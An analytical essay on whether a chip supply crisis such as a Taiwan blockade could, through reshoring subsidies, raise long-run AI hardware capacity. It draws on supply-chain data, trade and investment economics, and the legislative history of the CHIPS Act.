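# Chip supply shocks, reshoring subsidies and long-run AI capacity

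## Chips, supply shocks and the argument that a crisis could add AI capacity

An AI accelerator is a chip that trains and runs AI models; Nvidia's data-center processors are the best-known examples. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the processors at the core of these accelerators, largely in Taiwan, which China claims. AI capacity (the world's computing power for training and running AI models) grows only as fast as new accelerators reach data centers, so AI would slow down if those chips stopped arriving.

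Some people also expect an opposite effect. A cutoff might frighten governments into paying for extra chip factories, and some years later the world might have more AI hardware than if the cutoff had never happened. The usual precedent is the chip shortage of 2021, when car plants stood idle because they lacked cheap chips. In August 2022, the United States enacted the CHIPS and Science Act. Rinehart and Kirchhoff's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act* puts the funding for the semiconductor industry at $52.7 billion, plus about $24 billion in tax credits. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on how companies make accelerators, which differs from how they make chips for cars.

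### From design to data center

American companies do most of the design, the first step in making a chip. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, lists the main designers as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps data-center operators such as Google design their own chips. Most of these firms own no chip factory. They send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies to sell.

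The foundry's factory, or fab, uses light to print the circuit onto silicon wafers in layers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print the finest patterns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's output at the newest processes. Work at the fab begins roughly 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships.

Each accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. The three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes of this memory, more than double the 141 gigabytes of the older H200, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components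 Explorer* (2026).

Advanced packaging then joins the parts. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, which gives far denser connections than ordinary packaging. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. The last stage is assembly into circuit boards and server racks. This stage is harder to trace, but much of it takes place in Asia and the United States, and some in countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico.

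Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each of these chokepoints with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing, which gets far more attention from regulators, scores 1,410. Akimitsu adds that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, a rise in its price barely changes the price of the product, so the danger is losing the input altogether. That is true of gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone, but less so of memory, which now makes up a large share of component cost.

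The main bottleneck also changes over time. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the constraint, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Processor wafers were easier to get. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, with the rest going into phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI companies could therefore outbid phone makers if processor wafers alone ran short, but they would have few other buyers to outbid in a packaging shortage.

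### Why a new fab takes years

A fab for advanced processors costs $20 billion to $40 billion to start up, according to 2023 figures from Rinehart and Kirchhoff. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* compiles fab costs over time, including about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. A new fab using 1990s technology still costs $700 million to $1.3 billion.

Besides money, a fab needs special foundations and enormous clean rooms, because dust and vibration ruin work at this scale. Intel's plans for two fabs in Ohio called for enough structural steel to build eight Eiffel Towers. The owner also has to get permits, hire specialist construction firms and find trained staff. Even then, an advanced chip can take 26 weeks to go from start to market. Costs fall with practice (economists call this learning by doing), which is one reason TSMC and Samsung put new fabs next to old ones. A company that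 builds far from its existing plants loses part of that advantage. Rinehart and Kirchhoff cite an industry estimate that a fab in the United States costs about 30% more over ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore.

Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* that little can improve supply in the short term, because changing what the industry can produce takes several years. A fab that a government orders during a crisis will probably open after the crisis is over.

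### The shortage of 2021

The shortage began because chip buyers misjudged demand. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, they expected a long slump and canceled orders, and manufacturers cut production. Then people working and studying at home bought computers and other electronics, and the buyers who had canceled returned to find a long backlog. *Ensuring American Leadership in Microelectronics* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2021) gives this as the main cause, and also mentions congested shipping and Chinese companies stockpiling chips against US trade restrictions. The shortage worsened in February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas stopped fabs belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon, and again in March, when a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan halted its production of automotive chips for three months.

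Kanungo and colleagues list a loss of $60 billion for the shortage as a whole, compared with $171 million for the Renesas fire and roughly $300 million for Samsung's frozen fab. The figures are rough, but they fit the official view that demand caused most of the damage. General Motors kept a plant in Kansas City closed from February to September 2021. Rinehart and Kirchhoff quote an estimate that carmakers cut nearly 20 million vehicles from their schedules between 2021 and 2023.

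Those missing chips were mostly old designs. Cars and kitchen appliances run on types that many manufacturers had stopped making to concentrate on newer, more profitable ones. Advanced processors and memory were also in short supply, and cryptocurrency miners competed with gamers for graphics chips, but the factories that shut were car factories, and AI accelerators were not central to the shortage. The episode is therefore some evidence of how governments react to a chip shortage, but little evidence of how one affects AI.

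### Shortage, blockade, destruction

In a market shortage like that of 2021, the fabs are physically intact, apart from the odd fire or storm, but cannot make enough of what buyers want. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* contrasts an invasion with the pandemic shortage, which it attributes to temporary mismatches of capacity.

In a blockade, China would use force or threats to cut off Taiwan's sea and air trade, leaving the fabs undamaged. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a possible crisis in which TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion and Beijing privately offers to buy 51% of the company. In this scenario, Beijing promises safe passage for ships and aircraft if Taipei and TSMC accept, and suggests that military "exercises" will continue for weeks or months if they do not. The research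 firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion, as reported by Fortune (2023).

War could also destroy the fabs. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, quotes an industry study estimating that replacing Taiwan's foundries after a permanent loss would take at least three years and $350 billion. That estimate predates the AI boom, and the cost would be higher now. All that spending would go first to restoring lost capacity.

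For this reason, the argument about extra capacity applies to shortages and blockades, but much less to destruction. After a shortage or a blockade, the old fabs resume normal supply, and whatever capacity governments have built in the meantime adds to it. However, a blockade that suddenly cut off power or essential chemicals might also damage fabs, even without an attack on them. A US congressional commission, which Defense Priorities also quotes, warned in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown damages a fab's equipment, and that repair or replacement could take months or years.

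### The argument in five links

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The shock moves governments to act.
2. They commit money.
3. The money builds capacity that would not otherwise exist.
4. The capacity survives the return of normal supply.
5. It can serve AI, and it comes soon enough to matter.

All five steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. They are not really independent, since a longer blockade would presumably make governments act sooner and keep paying for longer. The calculation only illustrates how quickly the combined probability falls when an argument depends on several steps that each sound likely.

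A crisis could plausibly lead governments to act and spend, as they did after 2021, although it is unclear how far the shortage caused the CHIPS Act. Additionality, the share of an investment that would not have happened without the subsidy, is harder to establish because chip companies also build fabs without subsidies. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the lithography machines to go in them. A subsidy may also change only where a fab is built. If TSMC builds a fab in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan, US capacity grows but global capacity does not.

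When the blockade lifts, Taiwan's fabs start shipping again, and the new plants have to compete with these more experienced, lower-cost producers or depend on subsidies. A government might keep paying for the redundant capacity as insurance against losing Taiwan's chips again, or it might lose interest and stop.

A fab that makes car chips does not add AI capacity. A leading-edge processor fab does so only if the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging grows too, and the figures for 2025 suggest that, of the three, AI companies needed extra processor wafers least. Epoch AI expects advanced processor capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as the next generation of accelerators moves to a newer process and AI takes a larger share of the output. If that happens, new leading-edge fabs would help AI more than they would have in 2025.

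### Higher than what?

The claim that "AI capacity would end up higher than before" is interesting only if it means higher than it would have been by then without the crisis, not just higher than it was right before the crisis.

If chip capacity keeps growing at anything like its recent pace, growth alone will probably make it higher a few years after almost any temporary crisis than it was when the crisis began. Epoch AI, drawing on industry estimates, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is nearly a fivefold rise in two years, and no blockade prompted it.

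In a hypothetical example, annual world output of accelerators starts at 100 and would grow by 30% a year without a crisis, reaching 371 after five years. A blockade halves output, governments spend heavily on new fabs, and output reaches 300 by the fifth year. That is three times the pre-crisis level but about a fifth less than it would have been without the blockade. Even if the new fabs raised output to 400, the total computing power in use could stay below the no-crisis path for some time after annual output had overtaken it, because of the accelerators that weren't made during the lean years.

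Some reshoring happens even without a crisis, because the threat of a cutoff already prompts governments to act. TechSpot reports that US officials used the prospect of higher tariffs to press TSMC to expand in Arizona, and that Washington took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in CHIPS money it had promised the company. Factories built because of this pressure would exist without a blockade, so they cannot be counted as a gain from one.

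### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to defend all five links together. There are only partial versions, most of them written to answer other questions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports one part of the argument that a crisis could add AI capacity, the value of new fabs. It recommends incentives for domestic production of AI chips, both to guard against the loss of Taiwan and because a country's economic power may come to depend on how many such chips it has, "a supply that domestic manufacturing can expand". But it proposes the fabs as preparation for a crisis, and its reasoning doesn't require a crisis to get them built. Rinehart and Kirchhoff support the political part, that a crisis can lead governments to subsidize fabs. They call the pandemic's supply troubles the "crucible" for the CHIPS Act, but leave the wider debate over industrial policy to others.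 Defense Priorities also wants more chipmaking in the United States and allied countries, but it advises Washington to keep the peace with Beijing long enough for the new investments to take hold, which weighs against the idea that a crisis would be useful.

Writers on AI forecasting have mostly looked at the damage a chip supply shock would do. The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* holds that a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to computing power. Its author is unsure which country would come out ahead, says much depends on how quickly US production could grow compared with China's, and asks for someone to model this. A prediction-market question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, does weigh a possible gain against the loss, but the gain would come from military research spending rather than fabs.

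*Slowing Moore's Law* addresses this argument most directly, and is skeptical of it. The essay considers whether governments could hold back computing by restricting chip factories, and responds to the objection that a serious slowdown would simply encourage smaller fabs in more places. It argues that the industry is centralized because scale and experience make chips so much cheaper, so spreading production out would raise prices and slow progress. The essay is about a deliberate and lasting restriction, whereas a blockade would end and subsidies could cover part of the extra cost. Still, if it is right about scale, fabs built around the world in response to a crisis would struggle to compete once Taiwan's resumed production.

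## Economic theory on whether capacity built in a crisis lasts

Economic theory describes four effects that could turn a temporary shock into a lasting gain. First, a fab with higher costs than its Taiwanese rivals will not necessarily close when they start shipping again, because much of its cost went into building it and closing would not recover that money. Second, companies may hold too little spare capacity before the shock. Third, experience makes later production cheaper. Fourth, governments tend to keep some of the programs they start in emergencies.

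Other effects work in the opposite direction. Investors often wait when the future is uncertain. Scattered fabs lose economies of scale, subsidies can move factories without adding any, and a glut after the crisis discourages the next round of building. Nearly all of this theory concerns a single company or country, whose gain may be another's loss, so each mechanism implies more chips worldwide only if an extra condition holds.

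### Who pays for spare capacity

A company that runs out of chips loses the profit on the goods it would have made. Its customers lose too, because many would have paid more than the price. The company has no reason to count their loss when it decides how much to spend on a backup supplier. On this reasoning, companies hold too little backup capacity, and a crisis that made the risk obvious might lead governments to correct the shortfall.

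Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, showed that the reasoning is incomplete. In their model, each firm turns one critical input into its own version of a consumer product. It can buy the input at home, where it costs more, or abroad, where supply is riskier. It can also pay a second fixed cost to have a supplier in each place. Disruptions sometimes hit a single supplier and sometimes a whole country. A firm with a backup stays open more often, but then it takes some of its sales from other firms that have also stayed open. It ignores their loss just as it ignores its customers' gain, so companies could easily spend too much on backups. Firms also charge more than their costs, so people buy too little of these goods, especially when a shortage has left fewer competitors.

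The right policy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In the textbook case, where the elasticity is the same at every price, the customers' gain and the rivals' loss cancel out exactly, leaving only the problem of high prices. A government that cannot subsidize purchases directly should then subsidize diversification (having suppliers in both countries) without favoring either country. For many consumer goods, however, buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises. The rivals' loss then outweighs the customers' gain, and the government may do better to tax diversification than to subsidize it, unless overall demand for the goods is very elastic.

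The model's case for reshoring comes from differences in cost, not risk. If both countries are equally safe but foreign inputs are much cheaper, most firms with a single supplier buy abroad. A foreign disruption then leaves few goods on sale at home, so it makes sense to subsidize domestic sourcing. If costs are equal and the foreign country is riskier, firms already favor home suppliers. The worst shortages then come when home suppliers fail, so the government should encourage some firms to buy abroad. In one simulation with a large enough difference in risk, the best policy includes a tax on firms that buy only at home. Taiwan is both cheaper than the United States and more exposed to a blockade. When cost and risk both differ, Grossman and colleagues find that the best policy depends on which difference matters more.

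The model fits chips only loosely. Its suppliers can deliver any quantity at a constant cost, whereas chip shortages happen because fabs are full. It also covers a single period, so a past blockade would matter only if it changed what people believed about the chance of another. And it counts only the welfare of the country that buys the finished goods, which leaves out idle fabs abroad.

Whether companies diversify or reshore affects world capacity. A company that diversifies adds a supplier and keeps the old one, while a company that reshores may drop the old one. Diversification raises world capacity if the old supplier does not shrink as orders move away. AI gains only if both fabs then run, because a fab that stands idle as insurance makes no accelerators. But a fab running at full capacity has nothing to spare in the next crisis. A government that funds a fab as insurance would therefore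 want to keep some capacity free, while an AI company would want all of it used to make chips.

### Sunk costs and a fab that outlives the crisis

Hysteresis is an effect that remains after its cause has gone. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, used it to explain why American firms might not win back the markets they had lost while the dollar was very strong in the early 1980s. In their model, a foreign firm pays a cost N to enter the American market and a smaller cost M in each later period to stay there. It enters when the dollar rises above one threshold, E₁, and leaves when the dollar falls below another, E₀. If Y is its operating profit, then

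Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M.

Entering costs more than staying, so the entry threshold, E₁, is higher than the exit threshold, E₀. Between the two, the firm stays in the market if it was already in and stays out if it was not. A rise in the dollar brings the firm in only if it is large enough to reach E₁, and the firm then remains when the dollar returns to its old level.

Baldwin and Krugman call their models "highly simplified" and treat the firm as the only possible foreign supplier. But there is some evidence for the effect. Campbell (2020) compared American manufacturing sectors with more and less exposure to trade, and compared the United States with Canada during Canada's own currency boom in the mid-2000s. Campbell found that temporary currency shocks had surprisingly persistent effects on American manufacturing.

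With chips, the shock would be a subsidy or a period of high prices. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, of which $5 billion is for a building that lasts for decades and $15 billion is for equipment that lasts ten years. At normal prices it sells $4.2 billion of chips a year and spends $3 billion on staff, materials and power. That leaves $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion over ten years, so no company would build it.

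During a blockade, a government offers a company a $9 billion grant to build a fab. The company now has to find only $11 billion, so it builds the fab. Then the blockade ends, prices return to normal and the government stops paying. The fab still earns $1.2 billion a year more than it costs to run. If nobody wants to buy the used equipment, the owner gains nothing by closing, so the fab keeps running.

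After ten years the equipment wears out. A new set would cost $15 billion and again earn only $12 billion, so the owner closes the fab and the extra chip production ends.

| Decision | Cost still to be paid | Yearly surplus needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build the fab | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Replace the equipment | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Keep running until the equipment wears out | Operating costs only | Anything above zero |

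These figures leave out interest. At an interest rate of 8% a year, building a fab would need a surplus of about $3 billion and renewal about $2.2 billion, but the order of the thresholds stays the same. The crisis has a permanent effect only if the normal surplus falls between the thresholds for renewal and for building, which are $1.5 billion and $2 billion in the table. In that range, no company would have built the fab without help, but its owner will keep replacing the equipment. The range is narrow because three-quarters of the money went on equipment, and it would be wider if the building itself made up more of the cost.

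A fab can also survive without adding much AI capacity. Its old equipment may keep making chips for cars or networking gear at a profit long after the best accelerators have moved to a newer process. In practice, owners replace equipment in stages, so they may stop investing well before the last machine wears out.

Baldwin and Krugman's theory is about which firms supply a market, and an entrant may only take sales from existing firms. World capacity rises only if the new fab keeps running and does not cause another fab to close or go unbuilt. Hysteresis can also make capacity losses permanent. If prices slump after the crisis and a marginal fab elsewhere closes, a return to normal prices will not be enough to reopen it.

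### Learning by doing

Experience could save the fab in the example. If it cut the fab's yearly operating costs by a tenth, to $2.7 billion, and prices did not change, the fab's surplus would reach $1.5 billion and the new equipment would just pay for itself.

As chipmakers gain experience, they cut costs mainly by producing fewer defective chips. Early in the production of a new memory chip, as much as 90% of the output may be defective, and experience can bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect of experience on cost for DRAM, the standard computer memory, using quarterly data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. In their model, a firm's unit cost is proportional to E^β, where E is its experience and β is negative, so each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^β. They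 estimated cuts of 10% to 27%, depending on the chip, and averaging 20%, which corresponds to a β of about −0.32.

In this model, a firm's experience is all the chips it has made so far plus a fraction of those other firms have made. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from other domestic ones, so a government that subsidizes its own chipmakers also helps those in other countries.

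They had no direct cost data and inferred costs from prices, so the results depend on assumptions about how firms set prices. Allowing for a general decline in costs barely changed the average, but it cut the estimate for one generation from 18% to about 1%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* later reported smaller learning effects for DRAM after allowing for firms that make several products at once, and found that learning is fastest when a product is new. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries rather than memory makers and estimated a learning rate of about 22%, with some of the learning crossing borders.

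A lasting advantage also requires that experience with one generation of chips help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carry-over in only two of the seven generations they tested. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit memory, seven new firms entered successfully and five left, which suggests that past experience was not decisive. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from industrial policy for these chips would probably be "extremely short-lived". By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive learning between generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. Goldberg and colleagues also found that foundries apply what they learn from one process to others.

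High-bandwidth memory is made of DRAM chips, so the weak carry-over in DRAM is a bad sign for AI, although the data are more than thirty years old. A new processor fab might keep more of its head start than a new memory fab.

Learning raises world capacity if the new fabs' production adds to what existing fabs would have made and if costs fall far enough for buyers to want the extra chips. If orders only move from Taiwan to Arizona, fabs in Arizona gain experience that fabs in Taiwan would otherwise have gained. A blockade may also interrupt learning in Taiwan if fabs there stop work because they cannot ship.

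### Programs that outlast the emergency

If the fab cannot pay for new equipment, the government might. In the example, the government would have to add $3 billion, a third of the original grant, every ten years.

There is an old argument that governments keep spending after emergencies. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that British public spending rose from 9% of national output in 1890 to 37% in 1955. It rose in steps, peaking around each war and then settling above its prewar level. The steps remained even when Peacock and Wiseman excluded debt interest, war pensions and peacetime defense.

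Peacock and Wiseman explained this with a "displacement effect". In quiet times, voters' resistance to higher taxes holds spending down. In a war they accept higher taxes, and they continue to accept them afterwards because a tax is easier to keep than to introduce. Wars also expose problems that people had overlooked, which they call the "inspection effect". Bombing in the Second World War forced the state to take over work that voluntary hospitals had done, which helped lead to the National Health Service. The inspection effect is the closest parallel to a chip shortage, because a shortage exposes politicians to how much their economy depends on a few foreign fabs.

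The economist Robert Higgs describes a similar "ratchet effect" in the United States. In *Government Growth*, he writes that governments reversed much but not all of their wartime expansion, and that New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. US government spending rose from 7.5% of GDP in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, and had reached 27% by 1960, after a depression and another world war.

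A program to build fabs might still not last, because total spending can stay high while the government drops chips and pays for something else. Peacock and Wiseman say that lasting increases are not inevitable, and they found no permanent rise in spending that they could plausibly attribute to ordinary business cycles. A shortage like the one in 2021 looks more like an economic disruption than a world war, but a blockade, with its threat of fighting, would be closer to the cases they had in mind. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group in political economy, notes that in Higgs's theory a crisis is not enough by itself, because ideas about the proper role of government must also favor expansion.

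The form of the support probably matters too. A tax credit without an end date continues unless opponents get it repealed, so its supporters don't have to win approval for more funding, as they do when a grant runs out. Either way, world capacity stays higher only if the support continues and pays for fabs that companies would not otherwise have built elsewhere.

### Reasons to wait

A company that starts building a fab during a blockade does not know whether Taiwan will be shipping chips again when the fab opens. Such great uncertainty may discourage investment despite high prices.

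Zhao, an economist who has taught the theory of investment under uncertainty, uses the example of a project that costs $84 to illustrate the problem. The project will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal odds, and the investor will find out which next year. At an interest rate of 10%, the average payment of $10 a year is worth $100, so investing now has an expected gain of $16.

Waiting is better because the investor avoids the bad outcome, though at the loss of a year's income. If the payment turns out to be $5, the project is worth $50 and the investor stays out. If it is $15, the project is worth $150 and the gain is $66. Half of $66, discounted by a year, is $30. Waiting is better only if the investor can delay, learns something by waiting, and cannot easily undo the investment.

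In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Uncertainty affects the size of investments as well as their timing. Pindyck, an economist at MIT, calculated that even moderate uncertainty makes a firm's best level of capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse its investments.

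A subsidy can persuade an investor to invest now instead of waiting, and it costs the government less if it has a deadline. In Zhao's example, a $14 subsidy available only this year raises the gain from investing now to $30, the same as the gain from waiting. If the investor can still claim the subsidy next year, waiting also becomes more attractive, and the government has to offer almost $26 to get the project started now. A promise to buy the output could also work, because it removes the bad outcome that the investor is waiting to rule out.

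Uncertainty also makes owners slow to close a fab, because they may regret it if prices recover. It therefore strengthens hysteresis in both directions, with fewer fabs started and existing ones kept open longer. A crisis still raises world capacity if governments take on enough of the risk, or if companies expect strong demand whether or not Taiwan's supply returns, as AI companies might well do. A chipmaker that fears losing customers to a faster rival also has less to gain from waiting to build.

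### Fabs in more places, or just in different places

Learning by doing makes it expensive to split production between sites. Suppose the first batch of chips costs $100 and the cost per batch falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. If one site makes eight batches, its cost falls to about $51 per batch. If two sites make four each, their cost falls only to $64. If each site learns a third as much from the other's output as from its own, as Irwin and Klenow's estimates suggest, the cost is about $58, still 14% more than at the single site.

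The loss matters less in a growing market. If total output doubled to 16 batches, each site would have made eight batches itself and would be at least as efficient as the single site was before. World capacity can therefore rise while production spreads out, if demand can fill several efficient fabs or subsidies cover the extra cost for as long as it lasts.

Relocation is a different problem, because the new fab may be efficient and still add nothing to total capacity. Say a fab costs $130 in America and $100 in Taiwan, in line with the cost gap that Rinehart and Kirchhoff cite. A $30 subsidy from Washington makes the cost the same in both countries, but gives the company no reason to build more fabs in total. A $40 subsidy lowers the American cost to $90, so some fabs that were not worth building at $100 may become worth building.

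Even a $40 subsidy may fail to add capacity if the budget is limited. Suppose a company plans ten fabs in Taiwan and the US government can subsidize only three. The company takes the money, builds three in America and builds the other seven in Taiwan as planned. An eleventh fab would get no subsidy and would still be too expensive at $100. An open-ended tax credit would also apply to the eleventh fab, so it is more likely to add capacity than equally generous grants from a fixed budget.

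When several governments compete, they usually bid for some of the same fabs, and much of the money may end up as extra profit for chipmakers. But if every government offers more than enough to cover its cost disadvantage, building fabs gets cheaper everywhere. Goldberg and colleagues argue that a subsidy race could raise world output, especially if a little experience brings most of the cost savings, so that newcomers quickly catch up and compete with the leaders. Output is also more likely to rise if firms learn from one another across borders, but companies and governments can limit that learning by cutting a country off from the newest technology. The argument is still theoretical, because Goldberg and colleagues have not published the simulations that would test it.

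The supply of equipment also limits how much capacity subsidies can add. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If it cannot increase its output quickly, governments that subsidize leading-edge fabs will compete for the same machines, and each one that goes to Ohio will leave one fewer for Taiwan. World capacity can rise only as fast as ASML and the other equipment makers expand, although several years of generous subsidies might persuade them to expand.

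### When supply returns

Governments and companies reacting to the same crisis are likely to order fabs at about the same time. Those fabs would then open at about the same time, possibly just as Taiwan's output returns. Prices would fall, and chipmakers would postpone plants they had intended to build with their own money.

Irwin and Klenow assumed an elasticity of demand of 1.8 for DRAM, in line with older estimates. At that elasticity, a 10% increase in supply would lower the price by roughly 5%. For the fab in the earlier example, this would cut revenue by more than $200 million a year and reduce the surplus by nearly a fifth, from $1.2 billion to just under $1 billion. Even a modest glut can therefore do a lot to discourage the next investment. In the worst case, each subsidized fab replaces a private one that would have opened a few years later, so the crisis affects only the timing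 of new capacity and who pays for it.

Governments may also respond to low prices by restricting production. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government encouraged its memory makers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect on two generations of DRAM as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs.

How much a glut matters depends mostly on how fast demand is growing. If demand grows by 30% a year, it absorbs a 10% surplus in less than five months, and few companies would cancel a fab over such a short glut. If demand grows by 5% a year, absorbing the surplus takes about two years, long enough for chipmakers to cut their plans and for the weakest fabs to close.

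## The legislative record: how far the 2021 shortage caused the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act is the best-known case of a government paying for fabs after a chip shortage. But senators had proposed the subsidies, and Congress had authorized a program to pay them, before car plants began closing for lack of chips, so the shortage did not start the legislative process.

### Before the shortage

On May 15, 2020, TSMC (2020) announced plans to build a fab in Arizona. The fab would process 20,000 wafers a month from 2024, using 5-nanometer technology, the most advanced then in production. TSMC cited a "mutual understanding and commitment to support" from the federal government and the state, although Congress had not yet approved any money for fabs.

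Less than four weeks later, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first CHIPS bill. It offered chipmakers a tax credit worth 40% of what they spent on fabs and equipment through 2024, with smaller credits until 2027, and $10 billion to match state and local incentives. In the announcement by Cornyn's office, the sponsors talked about national security, dependence on foreign factories and competitors who were catching up, but none of them mentioned a shortage. Representative Michael McCaul, who sponsored the bill in the House, said that the Chinese Communist Party aimed to dominate the whole semiconductor supply chain.

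Later that June, Tom Cotton, Josh Hawley, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and six other senators introduced a similar bill, the American Foundries Act (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S*, 2020). On July 21, the Senate voted 96 to 4 to add Cornyn's proposal to the annual defense bill (Senate Press Gallery, 2020).

Two days after that vote, Cornyn and Warner explained their reasons at an event covered by the military news site Breaking Defense (2020). Cornyn called China "the number-one rival" of the United States and cited an estimate that Asia would have 83% of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030. He admitted that subsidies were uncomfortable for people raised to believe in free markets. Warner was worried about China's lead in 5G mobile networks and compared the situation to the shock of Sputnik. Cornyn has since traced the idea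 to before COVID, saying in a speech that two members of Donald Trump's cabinet, Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, had already raised the alarm about chips by then (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom*, 2026).

The defense bill became law in January 2021. It authorized the Commerce Department to help pay for fabs, with grants normally limited to $3 billion each, but it did not provide the money, which Congress has to appropriate separately. A year later, CSIS's *The CHIPS for America Act*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, noted that the program was still unfunded.

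### From authorization to money

By then the shortage was in the news. In April 2021 the car makers' lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), wrote to the leaders of both parties asking them to fund the program in full and to reserve part of the money for the older types of chip that cars use. In May Schumer presented a plan to spend $52 billion over five years. The Senate passed it in June, by 68 votes to 32, as part of a much larger bill, the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act. The bill had $39 billion for manufacturing, including $2 billion for older chips.

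The House did not take up the Senate's bill, because its leaders wanted to write their own. In October 2021 a group of representatives from both parties urged them to move faster. Their letter, from the Office of Representative Debbie Dingell (2021), a Michigan Democrat, cited a forecast that the shortage would reduce North American production by 2.1 million vehicles that year. Nine governors, all but one of them Democrats, also asked for full funding because of the shortage, which *Whitmer Leads Bipartisan Coalition of Governors Calling on Congress to Pass Legislation* (Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer) called the "auto chip crisis".

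The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (January 2022), a survey of more than 150 chip producers and buyers, reported that buyers' median stock of the chips they had most trouble getting had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. With so little in reserve, an American factory might have to close if an overseas chip plant stopped for two or three weeks. Demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and fabs were already running at over 90% of capacity.

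The Commerce Department concluded that Congress must pass the $52 billion in funding. Yet the chips its survey respondents lacked were very different from those planned for production in Arizona. They included simple processors made with 40- to 250-nanometer technology, power-management chips, and chips for sensors.

The House passed its own bill in February 2022, but the two chambers could not agree on the many other programs they had attached. By summer, chipmakers were threatening to drop American projects unless Congress acted by August. Schumer put forward a narrower bill, which passed the Senate by 64 to 33 on July 27 and the House by 243 to 187 the next day. President Biden signed it on August 9. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the main incentives as $39 billion to support manufacturing, some of which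 could go to loans, and a 25% investment tax credit.

| | Money for manufacturing | Tax credit | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CHIPS bill, June 2020 | $10 billion | 40%, falling after 2024 | None in this form |
| Authorization, January 2021 | None | None | 96–4, as an amendment |
| Innovation and Competition Act, June 2021 | $39 billion | None | 68–32 |
| CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | $39 billion | 25% | 64–33 |

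In June 2020, before the 2021 shortage, senators were already proposing help on roughly the scale that became law. The budget for grants almost quadrupled between that first bill and the law, but the tax credit shrank. If a company spent $20 billion on a fab and all of it qualified, the full credit would have been worth $8 billion under the first bill. Under the law, the credit would be worth $5 billion, and a $3 billion grant would bring the total to the same $8 billion. Some companies later got larger grants, but the first bill also offered matching money on top of its credit.

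Nor did Congress need another car shortage to increase the subsidy. In 2025 it raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%.

### What the shortage added

Cornyn himself thought the crisis had helped the bill. In a Senate speech of February 2022, printed in the Congressional Record as *CHIPS for America Act*, he said that before the pandemic the bill would not have received "either such quick action or such broad bipartisan support". He said empty car lots had turned worrying statistics into real problems for people who had never thought about semiconductors.

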